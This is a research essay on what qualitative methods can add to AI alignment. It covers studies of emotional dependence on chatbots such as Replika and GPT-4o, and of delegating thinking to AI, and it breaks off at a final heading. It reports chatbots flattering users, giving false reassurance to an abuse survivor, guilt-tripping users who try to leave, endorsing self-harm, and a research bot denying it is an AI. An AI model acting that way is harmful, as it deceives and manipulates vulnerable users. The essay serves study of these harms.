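# What qualitative research on people's relations with AI can contribute to alignment

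## What are qualitative methods, and what could they tell alignment researchers?

Qualitative researchers collect people's words and actions, usually in the setting where they occur, and interpret them instead of measuring variables fixed in advance. As a rule of thumb, their data are mostly words rather than numbers (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020, *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*). *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines AI alignment as the task of ensuring that AI systems reliably do what people want. The two fields developed with little contact.

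People take part in the standard training procedure only briefly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described it in a 2024 blog post, developers recruit annotators, often with no special experience, and ask them to pick the better of several model outputs. A statistical model turns these choices into a score, and developers train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. The procedure does not track what users later do with the answers they get. Suppose two people get the same good advice from a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister. One uses it to prepare for a phone call, while the other feels better and never calls. Whether the chatbot helped them depends partly on what they did with the advice over the following weeks, which a rating of the answer cannot capture. Irving and Askell described a simpler case of the same gap,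 in which news feeds are trained on clicks and likes, which are easy to collect, instead of on what readers would prefer on reflection.

Surveys and experiments can also provide facts about use, but qualitative work is especially useful for finding things that nobody thought to measure. Busetto and colleagues cite an Australian study of why patients from Aboriginal communities came late, or not at all, to specialist hospital services. Interviews with patients and staff showed that transport was one of the main barriers, and that some communities had no bus to the hospital. A quantitative study could have counted late arrivals, but it could have tested only the explanations that the researchers already suspected.

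### Five methods and their blind spots

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics, asks open questions and follows up freely ("could you give an example?"), revising the list as they learn more. Interviews yield accounts of experience, opinion and motive, but they are weak evidence of behaviour. Morgan-Trimmer and Wood (2016) explain in *Ethnographic methods for process evaluations of complex health behaviour interventions* that people forget, report fewer drinks than they had, and leave out whatever seems irrelevant to them. Neupane, Dahal and colleagues (2026) note in *Data collection methods in qualitative research* that the interviewer's presence can also influence the answers.

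Written records can help keep an interview grounded in what was said. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, describe a study in which 22 people chatted for a month with "Day", a chatbot the researchers had built. In the interview, each participant first reread their own conversations and marked notable moments, then read excerpts from other people's. The researchers then revealed Day's hidden user profiles and conversational goals. Half the participants had described Day as having its own agenda. After the reveal, all of them revised their picture of it, but they kept talking about what Day "wanted". A yes-or-no survey question about whether chatbots have wants could easily have missed this, since people may deny it in principle but still talk as if chatbots do.

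Ethnography is long observation of people where they live or work, often for months or years, with the researcher taking part in the life of the group. It shows behaviour as it happens and how one behaviour connects to another. Morgan-Trimmer and Wood cite fieldwork among young men on the streets of a Scottish town. Earlier research had listed individual risk factors for smoking, and the fieldworkers saw how cigarettes started and reinforced friendships. People do behave differently when observed. Fieldworkers in four Kenyan health facilities recorded moments when they suspected people were acting to please them, and found that people soon relaxed (*Understanding the drivers of poor infection prevention control (IPC) practices*, 2025). Ethnography is slow and expensive, and it usually covers one social world. Some uses of AI are also too private to observe this way. An ethnographer in an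 office can watch who checks a model's output and who forwards it unread, but cannot easily sit beside someone who talks to a companion app in bed at night.

A diary study can, in principle, reach that person. Participants write entries over days or weeks, close to the events they describe. In *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students* (2026), researchers at two American medical colleges prompted students three times a week for 21 days about their use of AI. Open-ended diaries also let people set their own priorities. *Longitudinal online diaries with dental practitioners and dental care professionals* (2022) stresses this advantage over diaries built on preset factors. Because the entries are self-reports, they will omit habits the writer has stopped noticing. Their quality also depends on how well participants write, as *Exploring beyond norms* (2016), the protocol for a study of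 pregnant women in Sri Lanka, points out.

Co-design is research in which the people affected by a system help to specify or shape it, ideally from the definition of the problem to the finished product. The 2025 review *The use of co-design with young people for digital mental health support* found eighteen papers that defined their approach. No two definitions matched, though nearly all required active involvement. The data are prototypes, rules and participants' arguments while making them. These show what participants want once they have had to work out the details, but not how anyone will behave with a product that does not exist yet. Organisers can also undermine co-design. *Co-Design or Faux-Design* (2025) includes an account from Australia of teams designing safe spaces for people in suicidal crisis. The teams believed that one of their designs would win and be built, but learned after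 presenting them that this was never the plan.

The close reading of posts and chat logs derives from what Busetto and colleagues call document study. A log is an unusually good document because it records the interaction itself, word for word and in order. But it doesn't show whether the user followed the advice, what they didn't type, or why they stopped writing for three weeks. Public posts cover more of people's lives, but their writers chose to post and chose what to tell an audience.

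Researchers therefore combine methods. Busetto and colleagues give the example of delays in emergency stroke treatment. Researchers can read a hospital's written procedures to learn what care should look like, then observe what staff do. Where the two differ, they can interview the doctors to find out whether they have never seen the procedure, disagree with it, or lack the equipment to follow it. A company could use the same sequence to find out why its staff skip the checks in its policy on AI use.

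### From a transcript to a mechanism

An invented example shows how analysis proceeds. An interviewer asks a bookkeeper about the last time she used a chatbot for something personal. She answers:

> I'd had a row with my sister. Normally I'd ring Jo, but it was gone eleven, so I typed the whole thing in. It was nice about it, it said I'd been patient. And then I didn't ring Jo the next day either. I'd sort of had the conversation already.

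The analyst attaches short labels, called codes, to pieces of the passage. "Gone eleven" gets the code *friend unavailable*, "It said I'd been patient" gets *AI takes user's side*, and the last two sentences get *contact with friend dropped* and *need to talk already met*. The analyst can then pull out every passage coded *need to talk already met* across the transcripts. Suppose there are nine. One is from a man who, on the train, tells a chatbot about his boss and then finds he has nothing left to say at dinner. Another is from a student who rehearsed with the chatbot and still rang her mother afterwards.

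A theme is a pattern of meaning across such passages. One theme here might be "talking to the chatbot uses up the wish to talk to someone". "Emotional support from chatbots" would be a weaker candidate. Ginsberg, Babbott and Serlachius (2024) relay a test for themes in *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods*. If the researcher could have written the heading before the analysis, because it matches an interview question, it is a topic summary and not a theme.

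The analyst can use the theme to propose a mechanism, a step-by-step process by which something the system does changes what a person does, feels or believes. For example, late at night, when a friend like Jo is hard to reach, the chatbot answers at once. Its sympathetic reply eases the user's distress, which removes the reason to call, so Jo never hears about the row. After some months of this, the friends are less close and the next call is harder to make.

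The interview doesn't prove that chain. The bookkeeper might not have rung Jo even without the chatbot, or the two may have been drifting apart for other reasons. The student's case shows that the process can run the other way, and the analyst should ask what differed. But researchers can now check each link separately. A diary can record whether the call took place, and an experiment can vary whether the chatbot suggests making it. Morgan-Trimmer and Wood make the general argument from medical trials. A trial relates a few variables at the start to a few at the end, and researchers tend to rely on their own assumptions about what happens in between. Qualitative data give them some evidence about those steps.

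### Three ways to build the codes

The analyst drew the codes from the bookkeeper's transcript. Researchers in other traditions would have chosen codes differently, and that choice affects what a study can find.

Thematic analysis, which groups coded passages into themes that answer a research question, has several versions. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, defend one in which the researcher develops themes through open, repeated engagement with the data and treats their own subjectivity as a resource. On this view, researchers create themes rather than find them in the transcripts, so a second analyst who developed different themes would not show that the first was wrong.

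Grounded theory is more ambitious because it builds a general explanation of a process from the data instead of testing one against them. The researcher gathers interviews, sorts them into categories, connects the categories, and returns for more data until the explanation is coherent. In the bookkeeper's case, the researcher would try to explain how people come to replace one confidant with another, and under what conditions they don't.

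When researchers code with a fixed codebook, they choose the labels before they start coding the transcripts. The codebook defines each label and gives examples, and coders apply it to every transcript in the same way. This suits counting and comparing groups, but coders can miss things the codebook has no label for. In *Faculty adoption of AI-assisted teaching tools in Chinese higher education* (2026), a study of lecturers' use of these tools, two researchers began with 22 codes derived from established theories of technology adoption. After five transcripts, they had to add three more. One of the new codes covered lecturers who had adopted the tools to comply with their institution, without being persuaded of the tools' worth. With only the original codes, the researchers would have counted these lecturers simply as adopters.

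Labeling ten thousand chat logs, by hand or with a language model, eventually requires a fixed codebook. The Shanghai case is a reason to read some of the logs without preset categories before writing one.

### How much two coders agree

A codebook is useful only if different people apply it alike. The obvious check is the share of items on which two coders agree, but that figure flatters them, because coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

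kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take two coders who read 100 user messages and mark each one yes or no for *seeks reassurance*:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
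| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 60 messages, so observed agreement is 0.80. To calculate chance agreement, Cohen assumed that each coder keeps their own rate of yes and no but assigns labels at random. Both would then say yes to a message with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both no with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A common scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* (2011) uses that scale but acknowledges that its boundaries are arbitrary.

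The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare codes, and the conversations that worry alignment researchers most are often rare. Suppose two coders read 100 messages. Both say yes to 2 and both say no to 90. They disagree on the other 8, with each coder saying yes to 4 of them. They agree on 92 per cent of the messages, but chance alone would produce almost 89 per cent agreement, so kappa falls to about 0.29.

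Not every qualitative researcher wants to use kappa. It assumes that there is a right label for coders to converge on, and researchers who do reflexive thematic analysis in Braun and Clarke's sense reject that assumption. A high kappa also doesn't show that a code is well defined, because two coders who share a bad definition of *seeks reassurance* can still agree closely.

### Benchmarks and construct validity

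The last point applies to every kind of measurement, including benchmarks, which AI developers rely on most. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored automatically, that measures how often a model's outputs meet a set criterion. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, and they allow a fair comparison between models, which interviews cannot offer. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

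A reader replying to Hullman's post gave the example of WinoBias, a dataset developers often use to test language models for gender bias. It measures how strongly a model links occupations with "he" or "she". This is one kind of gender bias, and someone who treats the score as a measure of the model's gender bias as a whole assumes there are no other kinds. When Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed AI safety and ethics researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*, they found that worry about this kind of mistake was common, including among many of the technical researchers.

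The bookkeeper's case shows where qualitative work can help. A benchmark for healthy emotional support might use 500 single messages from distressed users and count how often the model's reply is kind and mentions other sources of help. A model could get full marks and still be the reason that Jo's phone does not ring, because the harm, if there is any, builds up over months and partly outside the chat. The benchmark's designers would learn from interviews which events their test items leave out.

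Questionnaires have the same problem, and interviews can expose it item by item. Yun and colleagues, in a second study with Day, compared participants' answers to a standard 57-item values questionnaire with the values a language model inferred from their chats. Five of 20 participants preferred the model's profile of their values to their own. One realised she had misread some questions, and another said she would always pick something in the middle, following Korean habits of response. A correlation coefficient would not explain these defects in the questionnaire data. The preference for the model's profile is weaker evidence, since some participants found the model's written reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot.

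### What Irving and Askell asked for

The best-known case for bringing social science into alignment is the 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI. They considered a plan to teach an AI system human values by asking people many questions. This plan could fail because of the people as well as the machine learning, since people have biases and limited knowledge. The quality of their answers also depends on how they are asked, and which ways of asking work best is an empirical question about humans.

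Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest arguments will be the most convincing. Irving and Askell thought debate could amplify a judge's abilities. Judges who can follow arguments and correct for their own biases would reach truths they couldn't reach alone, while weak judges would reward whichever debater exploited their weaknesses. Nobody knew whether people were good enough judges for debate to work. Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so the paper proposed running the experiment with people in all three roles. Today's models can argue fluently, but the question of how well people judge never depended on what models could do.

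The programme called for controlled experiments, with tasks that had known answers, trained debaters and enough participants for statistical significance. It listed fields including experimental psychology, economics, neuroscience and law, but not anthropology or sociology. Readers have often taken the title more broadly. In the forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a computational cognitive scientist complained that the paper described a job for only a few quantitative researchers with programming skills, with perhaps two openings a year at most.

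Even so, one of the paper's more instructive results came from something close to qualitative work. In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who picked the liar. Irving and Askell found that the judge had misunderstood the question, and that the honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. Studying this one case closely showed them why the honest debater had lost and gave them a remedy, which they couldn't have got from a win rate alone.

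Irving and Askell also explained why they were not much interested in people "in the wild". Most social science aims for results that hold in everyday life, but they wanted the best judgements people could produce, and could train the judges or drop the poor ones. This reasoning is sound for judges but does not apply to users, because a developer cannot screen out the bookkeeper who uses the chatbot late at night, when tired, for purposes nobody specified, the way it can remove an unreliable annotator from a dataset.

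How much this should influence alignment researchers is debatable. Hullman thinks research on how people use technology has most to offer when it makes developers rethink their objective, but expects few developers to want this because such collaborations are slow and their field moves fast. Another reader of the post objected that many alignment researchers worry about a powerful system with a hidden goal of its own, and that understanding users better would not solve that problem. The reader is largely right, because interviews with users are a poor way to find out what goals a model has internally, though they are much better for learning how months of use have affected those users.

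## How do people come to depend emotionally on a chatbot?

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of American teenagers in a 2025 survey had tried an AI companion, and about half talked to one at least a few times a month. Looking to a chatbot for comfort isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, crowds out every other source of support, or damages the person's autonomy. Interviews and forum posts can show how people become overreliant, but they are poor evidence of how many do.

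### Replika, the chatbot that seemed to need its user

One of the first detailed accounts is *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022), a study of Replika, a companion app that the company Luka launched in 2017 and advertised as a friend who doesn't judge. Two studies of its users in 2019 had found benefits and no serious harm to mental health. Laestadius and colleagues looked for both harms and benefits. They searched Replika's forum on Reddit for words related to loneliness, depression, suicide and other mental health problems, and kept 582 relevant posts from 2017 to 2021. Using grounded theory, they developed more than 70 codes, most of them phrased as actions, such as "Missing Replika".

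Existing models of technology dependence, built around things like social media, described a person who keeps using a product although it hurts them. Laestadius and colleagues found that pattern among Replika users, but they also found that users felt Replika had needs of its own that they had to meet, which the earlier models had left out. The app encouraged this feeling by generating backstories with family and health troubles, and messages about being lonely and missing the user. One user felt guilty about neglecting Replika and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another announced a plan to delete the app, and Replika "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked a forum how to cope with the guilt.

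Psychologists call this role-taking, which means that a person weighs their own wishes from their partner's point of view. It is a known feature of emotional dependence between people, a term Laestadius and colleagues borrowed for what they saw. Role-taking brings users back to the app because they feel that the chatbot is lonely too, and it makes leaving harder. This could happen even when users knew that Replika was not a person. One of them explained both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other.

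Most posts capture a single moment, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone from beginning to end. Pieced together from many posts, the process looks like this:

1. **Need.** A person is lonely or distressed and has few people to talk to.
2. **Disclosure.** They tell Replika about it, often in intimate detail.
3. **Response.** Replika answers with affection, and with troubles of its own.
4. **Attachment.** The user comes to value being needed as well as being comforted, and feels responsible for the chatbot.
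5. **Disruption.** The company changes the app, or the chatbot's replies turn cold or bizarre, and the user loses what may be their only support.

Many users posted on the forum in distress after every major software update. One had assumed that "even their Replika" hated them until they read about the update there. In late 2020, Luka moved many free features into a paid subscription. Several users could not afford it, and some of them mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

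Several users who had been suicidal also posted that talking to Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". It helped through companionship, including pretend hikes and dinners, and few users credited its therapy exercises. Some users thought their social skills with humans had improved. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the app had isolated them. But when users asked about suicide or self-harm, some of Replika's replies endorsed it.

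Laestadius and colleagues counted 218 posts with negative experiences and 144 with positive ones. The ratio is weak evidence about the average user, because they had searched a fan forum for words like "depressed". The role-taking, in which users felt they had to attend to the chatbot's needs, is more interesting than the count and remains a concern. Monti et al. (2026) studied their own experience with Replika alongside a philosophical and legal critique, and object that the app demands emotional attention that it cannot return.

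### How a general-purpose chatbot becomes a confidant

Volpato and colleagues studied people who used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Twenty-four adults, most of them young and living in UK cities, kept a diary for two weeks. After each conversation in which they sought support, they answered twelve questions about why they had started it, how they had felt and whether they had trusted the replies. The researchers collected 92 entries, interviewed all the participants, and read 75 chat transcripts that participants chose to share. They excluded people taking medication for their mental health, so the most vulnerable users are probably missing.

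The participants' needs were often modest. All 24 mentioned convenience, and 17 felt safer from judgement or gossip than they would with a person. Some didn't want to bother friends or family. Nine were already using a chatbot for ordinary questions when they asked it something personal and found, in one case "accidentally", that the answer helped.

People then disclosed more, partly because the chatbots asked them to. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages. People also seem to disclose more when a chatbot remembers what they have told it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives a fuller account of the month-long study with "Day", whose participants were mostly in their twenties. Thirteen of the 22 became more confident and forthcoming when Day brought up details they had mentioned before. One woman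 told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends so that they wouldn't think badly of her. Eight participants held back to protect their privacy. The researchers had told everyone to chat as if strangers in a coffee shop might overhear, so people may well disclose more outside the study.

The transcripts in *Generative Confidants* are most useful for studying the next step, the chatbot's response. Chatbot messages averaged 266 words, and users' messages averaged 38. The chatbots reflected people's feelings back to them, called those feelings normal, and paid compliments. Some of the warm replies were also false. One participant had cut off an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation and that no abuser had found any of them.

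Participants named constant availability as one of their main reasons for relying on a chatbot. The transcripts of twelve participants contain repeated reminders that the chatbot was there whenever they wanted to talk, so the product may have strengthened a preference that an interviewer would naturally record as the user's own. Laestadius told Scientific American that being able to have one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries an "incredible risk of dependency".

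Twelve of the 24 users raised worries about addiction, isolation or sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The researchers found marked sycophancy in six participants' transcripts. A participant in the Day study said that when she vents, ChatGPT agrees with her and she spirals. She preferred Day, which changed the subject.

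People became attached through repeated use. In *Generative Confidants*, 22 of the 24 participants described feeling bad before a conversation and better during or after it, which gave them a good reason to come back. Seventeen had learned to shape the replies. One felt "unseen", rewrote her instructions to the chatbot, and reported in her next entry that she felt more seen. Eleven described a habit or growing closeness. One of them said that after six months he picked up the phone and started typing without really thinking about it. Yet 21 participants stressed that they controlled the conversation and judged the answers for themselves, including at least eight of the eleven who described a habit or growing closeness. Those eight may be right about each answer and still not notice how automatic starting a conversation has become.

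Role-taking is harder to find here. Volpato and colleagues report only themes that applied to at least a quarter of their participants, and none of those themes is about guilt or duty towards the chatbot. But in the Day study, one man stopped teasing Day with absurd messages because it "felt like I was being mean to someone", and another participant thought she had hurt Day's feelings and had to make up for it. The researchers had not recruited them for being lonely, and the two had known Day for a few weeks at most. However, Yun and colleagues had instructed Day to present itself as human and, in one of its two modes, to get bored. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

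People seem to become attached to chatbots in at least two ways. A companion that displays needs can keep people attached through guilt. An ordinary assistant can do so without seeming to need anything, because the relief it offers is always available. Developers would need a different remedy for each. Removing messages in which a chatbot says it is lonely would address the guilt, but not the habit of turning to an assistant for relief.

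### Calling it a tool and thanking it

A questionnaire would have trouble detecting either kind of attachment in people who don't recognise it in themselves. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes users of Replika and ChatGPT who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2026) use the term "relational dissonance" for a related gap between what people say an AI is to them and how they treat it once they are talking to it.

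One study observed this in three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, whose profession prizes control over their own interpretations. Each participant first answered a survey about AI. They then had 45 minutes with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise invented interview transcripts and write two research questions, and spent the last ten minutes reading each other's screens. Finally, they each picked an image that represented AI to them and discussed it as a group. This let the analysts compare each person's stated view with their chat log.

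Gulay and colleagues classed 14 of their 22 participants as mainly directing or training the AI, but found that people moved between roles too quickly for the labels to mean much. One participant described AI as a car that he was driving, yet praised it in his log ("Excellent work!"). Another began by assigning ChatGPT the role of an experienced researcher, then challenged one of its answers. ChatGPT replied that he was absolutely right to do so. It complimented him again after his next correction, and within minutes he was complimenting it in return. Some participants had assumed that everyone else simply used the AI, and were surprised to see colleagues treat it like a friend.

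A thank-you in these workshops is weak evidence that the researchers taking part were attached to the AI. Many people are polite out of habit, and others praise a model because they think it improves the output. The participants were also doing a set task in front of their peers, not looking for comfort, and Gulay and colleagues acknowledge that the setting may have produced some of the tension they recorded. The workshops are still decent evidence that what people say about AI is a poor guide to how they talk to it.

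### When the company removes the model

Many people discovered how attached they were to GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and most users lost access to it at once. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI brought it back within days as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

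In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. Two researchers coded every post. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 per cent expressed dependence on it for work; some expressed both. People wrote about grief and about not having had a chance to say goodbye. Many had named their chatbot and believed that its identity depended on the particular model, as did one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

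That belief affects what people can do about the loss. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Lai notes by contrast, some users tried to rebuild their companion on another service. If Rui is GPT-4o, he can't be moved, and users can only appeal to OpenAI. Lai found few posts about moving elsewhere. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found the same in a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, running to March 2026. Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main theme of only 2.3 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify.

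Wu used GPT-4o mini to apply a codebook to the posts. The most common kind of reason for keeping GPT-4o was trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, which appeared in 37 per cent of the posts that gave a reason. Practical help and attachment often went together. Among posts that mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working with GPT-4o, 63 per cent also mentioned trust or the relationship. This fits the diary-keepers' accounts of drifting from ordinary questions to personal ones, although the posts cannot show whether the practical help or the attachment came first.

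The protest expressed anger at having no say as well as grief. Lai found claims about users' rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Language about friendship and loss was also somewhat more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice, at 19 against 13 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real link, so the result doesn't prove that the grief and the anger are separate. It suggests that letting people choose when to switch might ease the dispute over rights without doing much for those who are grieving.

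The share of posts expressing attachment varied widely by source. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese ones and 38 per cent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, particularly a Japanese sense of self that is more bound up with other people. That is possible, but the study did not measure anyone's sense of self, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how they used ChatGPT. All three collections consist of posts by people who chose to write in public, some of them many times (Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts), so none of the percentages is an estimate of how many GPT-4o users were attached to it.

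### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

A frequent complaint in the protests was that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 difficult conversations. The scenarios included a panic attack, a recent bereavement and a lonely pensioner who talks to an AI every day. The researchers ran each script five times on each of three models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the new generation. A language model, rather than a person, rated all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

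| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the other two measures changed by more than chance would explain. The newer models were better at noticing danger but more inclined to give advice that they should have left to a professional. At particular moments, the gap could be larger than the averages show. In a script where a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better on safe advice in the panic attack script, scoring 9.7 to GPT-5-mini's 7.6.

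Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that people remember its best moments. This explanation doesn't easily fit their own finding that o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, since there was no campaign to save that model. They answer that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini. That may be true, but their explanation remains a guess because they didn't study users.

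There are also reasons to doubt the finding. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room for one to do better than another. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and the first author's company runs the scoring tool. The test did not include the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in August. Most importantly, each script starts with no shared history, so the test can't measure the loss people described, which was of a partner they had a history with. This is a problem of construct validity, because the judge's rubric defines empathy as attunement to the user's feelings and validation of them, while the protesters may have used the word to mean familiarity.

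The users' accounts and the measurements both indicate that the models behaved differently, but they differ on what changed. The accounts are better evidence of what the users had lost, but the test is far better evidence of whether a model recognizes a crisis, because a person in crisis is badly placed to notice that a warm reply has missed the crisis. The warmth might even make the failure harder to notice.

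### Does heavy use cause dependence?

Users' reports of how conversations affect them are consistent with the quantitative data. Almost all the diary-keepers felt better after a conversation. Anthropic's analysis of people who sought emotional support from Claude, which Volpato and colleagues summarise, found that users expressed themselves more positively as conversations went on, and that Claude rarely challenged them except for safety reasons. On attachment, Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which Replika users were more satisfied with their relationship with the app than with their close friendships, and only relationships with close family ranked higher.

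In 2025 Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use. According to Volpato and colleagues' summary, participants who talked to ChatGPT more than the experiment required reported less socialising, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. This matches the fears of the diary-keepers, one of whom thought that isolated people use chatbots more and become more isolated as a result.

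Although this result comes from a randomised trial, it is not experimental proof of harm, because participants decided for themselves how much extra time to spend. Randomisation supports comparisons between assigned groups, and the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone who was already lonely might both chat more and see fewer friends. Yun and colleagues cite a study that followed adolescents over time, in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The Replika users who said their loneliness came first would fit that result.

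Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that unhappy people are more likely to become dependent, but much weaker evidence that dependence makes them unhappier. The diary-keeper's loop requires both to be true. Relief after each conversation doesn't settle whether dependence makes people unhappier, because someone can feel better every evening and still have fewer friends by the end of the year.

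### What the tests of the time measured

Other researchers had found some of this earlier. In the 1990s, experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues showed the gap between what people say about machines and how they treat them. People applied social rules to computers without believing that the computers were human. The workshops added a close view of how a person's role shifts within one session with a machine that returns compliments. The link between heavy use and dependence was also in Fang and colleagues' data before Volpato and colleagues published their interviews.

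Role-taking is the clearest example of what measures of dependence on technology had missed. They covered continued use despite harm, but not users' worry about the technology's welfare. Psychologists knew the pattern from relationships between people, but researchers saw that it also applied to software only by reading Replika users' own posts. Now that researchers have described it, they could easily measure it with a questionnaire, for example by asking whether users feel guilty after a few days away.

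Tests of empathy in language models had a different limitation. According to Keeman and Keeman, one widely used dataset, Empathetic Dialogues, consists of single exchanges labelled with emotions, and researchers designed another framework, EPITOME, for peer support between humans. Later work has extended to longer conversations. In one comparison, people rated GPT-4's replies about 31 per cent more empathetic than replies by humans, but an analysis of the language traced the advantage to flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. Volpato and colleagues found much the same habits in their transcripts, where these habits seem to help bring people back. A developer who trained a model to score well on such ratings could increase emotional overreliance and record it as an improvement.

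In 2025, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But lower reliance on GPT-5 did not help predict how people would react to losing GPT-4o.

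## What do people hand over when they delegate to AI?

People can rely on a chatbot for comfort, but they also ask it to write, plan and decide for them, and they can come to depend on it for these tasks without feeling any affection for it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. In the online survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, participants described in their own words what AI dependence meant and whether they or anyone they knew had it, and rated statements from existing scales of dependence and addiction.

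Seventy-four of the respondents agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. Only five of them reported using one for companionship. On average, the 74 disagreed with the statements researchers use to measure dependence.

### Dependent, but not according to the scales

These are the median answers of the two groups, with the range of each answer scale in brackets:

| | Called themselves dependent (74) | Others (216) |
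|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use (1–7) | 5 | 3 |
| Change in use over time (1–7) | 5 | 4 |
| Length of a session (1–7) | 2 | 2 |
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" (1–4) | 3 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" (1–5) | 1 | 1 |

The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more, but their sessions weren't longer than the others'. This matters because some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, which someone who asks forty short questions a day would never see. Sessions in both groups were near the short end of the scale, however, so the study provides little evidence about whether very long sessions are harmful. Milton and colleagues don't think their data justify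 changing the law yet.

### Saving effort and handing over the thinking

Participants' accounts of dependence had three elements, which the researchers call chronic use, efficiency and delegation. Chronic use meant turning to the chatbot by habit for almost anything, whether or not it suited the task. One participant could no longer start a project without brainstorming with AI. Another knew someone who paused in every conversation to look things up with it.

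Efficiency meant saving time on something the person could have done themselves, such as working out a skincare routine. In delegation, people handed over the thinking as well. One student "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class. Another participant felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, and several used one to calm down or sort out their feelings.

Milton and colleagues separate efficiency from delegation by what the person still does. Someone who saves effort moves from making a thing to checking it, while someone who delegates stops exercising the ability at all. People's accounts don't fit this distinction neatly. One programmer, whom the researchers quote as an example of efficiency, let chatbots write large parts of their code and had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing and less time writing. If the programmer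 is right, moving from writing to reviewing can be enough to weaken a person's ability.

Others reported losing confidence as well as skill. One person knew logically that they could learn new things without a chatbot, but sometimes felt almost helpless without it. Another said they were getting better grades but learning less. Nobody tested these abilities, so the study shows only that people felt less able. Some of the harshest descriptions, including one of a "catastrophic nosedive" in personal development, came from people writing about somebody else. Milton and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026) as evidence that using AI can impair understanding and learning.

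### Did the scales miss a real dependence?

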